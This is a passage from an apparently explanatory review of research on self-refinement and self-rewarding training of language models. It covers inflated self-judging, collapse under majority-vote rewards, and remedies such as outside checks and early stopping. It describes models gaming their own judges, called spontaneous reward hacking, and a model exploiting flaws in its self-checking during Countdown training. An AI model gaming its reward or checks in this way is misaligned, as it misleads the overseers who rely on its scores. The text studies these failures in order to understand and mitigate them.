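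In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested how keeping earlier rounds in the prompt affects a model's grading. They took 23 college application essays written by people and had one model both revise and judge them for five rounds. Three people graded each version without seeing the other versions. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and then leveled off, while the human scores stalled and fell in the last round. The exception was grammar and punctuation, where both sets of scores kept rising. When the same model graded a single version without the history, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflated scores therefore depended on having the earlier rounds in the prompt, not just on using a model as the judge.

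Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. The judge's scores diverged from the human scores when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap wasn't statistically significant, though 23 essays per setting could be too few to detect a modest one. The researchers suspect that shared context leads both roles to misread the grading criteria in the same way.

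The problem was milder with GPT-4, and the human graders also found that its later essays improved. Among the LLaMA-2 models that Xu and colleagues tested, overrating leveled off after five rounds in the largest and kept growing in the two smaller ones. Both findings suggest that better models are less prone to score inflation. Developers have since replaced all of these models, however, so the experiments can't show how common the problem is in current models.

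### Training on the model's own verdicts

An inflated score spoils one answer, and training on that score can also spoil later ones. The most common way to train without correct labels is majority voting. The model answers each question several times, and every answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1. Other methods reward the model for being confident.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, applied the ideal-policy formula to voting. If the most common answer has probability $p$, one full round of training turns this into

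$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)},$$

where $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous model. If $e^{1/\beta}$ is 2, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, 73% and 84% in three rounds. Provided the same answer keeps winning the vote, its probability approaches 100% whether it is right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result.

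He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred. On the other three, training changed whether the preferred answer was correct.

Trained on 17,000 problems with a majority-vote reward, the same model at first matched and sometimes beat one trained on correct labels. Then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. He et al. tuned the training settings extensively, but even with the most stable ones, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The type of reward affected how the model failed. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability, and rewarding average certainty led to repetition.

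Other studies found the same rise and fall. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), voting roughly doubled accuracy at its peak. It at first matched training on correct labels for two sets of mathematics problems, but only training on correct labels kept improving accuracy after that. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), voting succeeded only for models that specialized in mathematics, and rewarding certainty led to collapse in every setting. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that the labels became steadily less accurate before the model's performance fell sharply, and that training stayed stable when the researchers hid the wrong labels.

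These results fit the simple view that a self-made reward helps a model that is mostly right and harms one that is mostly wrong, but another experiment by He and colleagues complicates that view. They trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. It learned the wrong answers, yet its accuracy on other problems rose. Over 600 steps, training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but led to collapse with 512 or more.

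Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for this threshold. In a simplified model of training, each yes-or-no problem has a parameter of its own, and all the problems also share one, such as a general preference for "yes". If the model says yes to a problem with probability $p$, a vote among three answers pushes that problem, on average, by

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

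Suppose the model answers yes 60% of the time on one problem and 40% on another. The pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel, so the shared parameter doesn't change. If chance then gives the model a slight preference for yes, raising the probabilities to 65% and 45%, the pushes become +0.068 and −0.024, and their net effect strengthens the preference. If the model had started out more certain, at 90% and 10%, the same shift would give +0.063 and −0.081, and the preference would shrink. In this model of training, a shared preference can grow only while the answers are uncertain, with probabilities roughly between 21% and 79%.

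As training makes the answers more certain, it closes this window. But with $N$ problems, each problem's own parameter receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives all of it. More problems therefore keep the window open longer. Ding calculates the critical number as

$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the influence of the shared parameter on each problem, $\delta$ is the size of the initial random imbalance, and $G$ is larger when the model starts out less certain. Above $N_c$, every problem ends up with the same answer.

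Simulations confirmed these predictions. In a small transformer, collapse disappeared when Ding removed the shared direction and returned when he restored it. The theory was less successful at predicting which of the transformer's training runs would collapse. It ranked the runs by risk, but its predictions were right no more often than if it had predicted collapse for every run.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why voting works as well as it does early on. Each weight update combines signals from many problems. With practical batch sizes, a problem's own signal accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect unless the wrong labels on many problems push the weights in the same direction. For five models, the average direction of training with votes was indistinguishable from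 the direction with correct labels.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted correct rewards and measured how closely the resulting training direction matched the correct one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the agreement at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule based on answer length reduced it to 0.29, and flipping 31% that way pointed training slightly backwards. Most of a vote's mistakes are more like the random flips, because each tends to be specific to its problem.

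Training on correct labels still gave better results than training on votes. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps and then took a vote among 64 answers to each problem in MATH-500. Training on votes raised the accuracy of this vote from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on correct labels raised it to 84.5%. The difference was much smaller for single answers, whose accuracy rose by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with correct labels.

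The two accounts are compatible. Ding concludes, as do Wilson and colleagues, that mistakes do the most damage when they push shared parameters in the same direction. Twenty steps may be too few for such a push to build up, and the mistakes in the votes were already accumulating slightly faster than chance would predict. The starting model also affects how soon collapse comes. In He and colleagues' tests, one Llama model failed by step 40, while a Qwen model already trained to reason was still receiving accurate rewards at the end. These experiments mostly used small models (Wilson and colleagues' had at most 8 billion parameters), so they don't show where the limits lie for the largest current models.

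### How well do the remedies work?

**Outside checks** have the strongest supporting evidence. If a judge never accepts a wrong answer, $f$ is zero and every accepted answer is right, however weak the generator. Xu and colleagues replaced their models' self-assessment with a scoring system that had access to a correct translation. It reported the place, type and severity of each error without supplying the correction. GPT-4 then fixed the sentence about the mice, and its human score rose from −11 to −2 and then −1. All three models improved over five rounds. The test is generous, though, because a user who already had a correct translation wouldn't need the loop.

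A model may be able to rely on its own checks if checking is easy enough. He et al. trained models on Countdown, a relative of the Game of 24, and rewarded them based on their own judgments of whether an expression reached the target. The accuracy of these rewards fell at first as the model exploited mistakes in its checking, then recovered, and the model kept improving. An untuned base model did this with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions did it with both. External checks can also be incomplete, as Stroebl et al. found with programming tests and the small bar puzzle showed with rules that fit every example.

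Restarting from the original prompt keeps a poor first answer from influencing later attempts. In Stechly and colleagues' puzzle experiments, restarting with a perfect checker gave most of the benefit of revision. Restarting doesn't help when the checker is unreliable or the model rarely produces a correct answer.

**A separate judge** helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the existing judge's. Suppose two judges each accept 90% of right answers ($s=0.9$) and 20% of wrong ones ($f=0.2$), and the loop requires both to accept. If their mistakes are independent, both accept a right answer 81% of the time and a wrong one 4% of the time. With a generator that is right 10% of the time, the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 33% with one judge to 69% with two. If the judges make exactly the same mistakes, it stays at 33%. In their survey, Tayal and colleagues report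 a similar pattern for debates between models, which help when the models are diverse but tend to produce redundant agreement when they share biases.

Separating the context may be easier than finding a different model, since hiding the history was enough to keep the scores close to the human ones in Pan and colleagues' experiment. Another option is to use more computation to find errors. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), which describes OSVerify, reports that breaking solutions into finer parts and searching each for errors led the judge to reject more of the wrong solutions. This lowered $f$, but the gains leveled off as computation increased.

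**Stopping early** works if the signal to stop comes from something other than the loop's own score, which can keep rising after the answers get worse. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* suggests holding back a small set of problems with correct answers and stopping when accuracy on them peaks. With a hundred such problems, the standard error of the accuracy is up to 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline. If no correct answers are available, He and colleagues' results favor training on a small number of problems, such as a single test set. For retries at answering time, when to stop depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, and the user may have more information about that than the model does.

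**Hiding authorship** has the weakest support. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, models rejected a false step more often when it was relabeled as someone else's, but their final answers didn't clearly improve. The newest closed models tested were Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A model may also favor its own style without an author label. Pan and colleagues didn't tell the judge that a language model was writing the essays, but the judge's scores still rose above the human scores.
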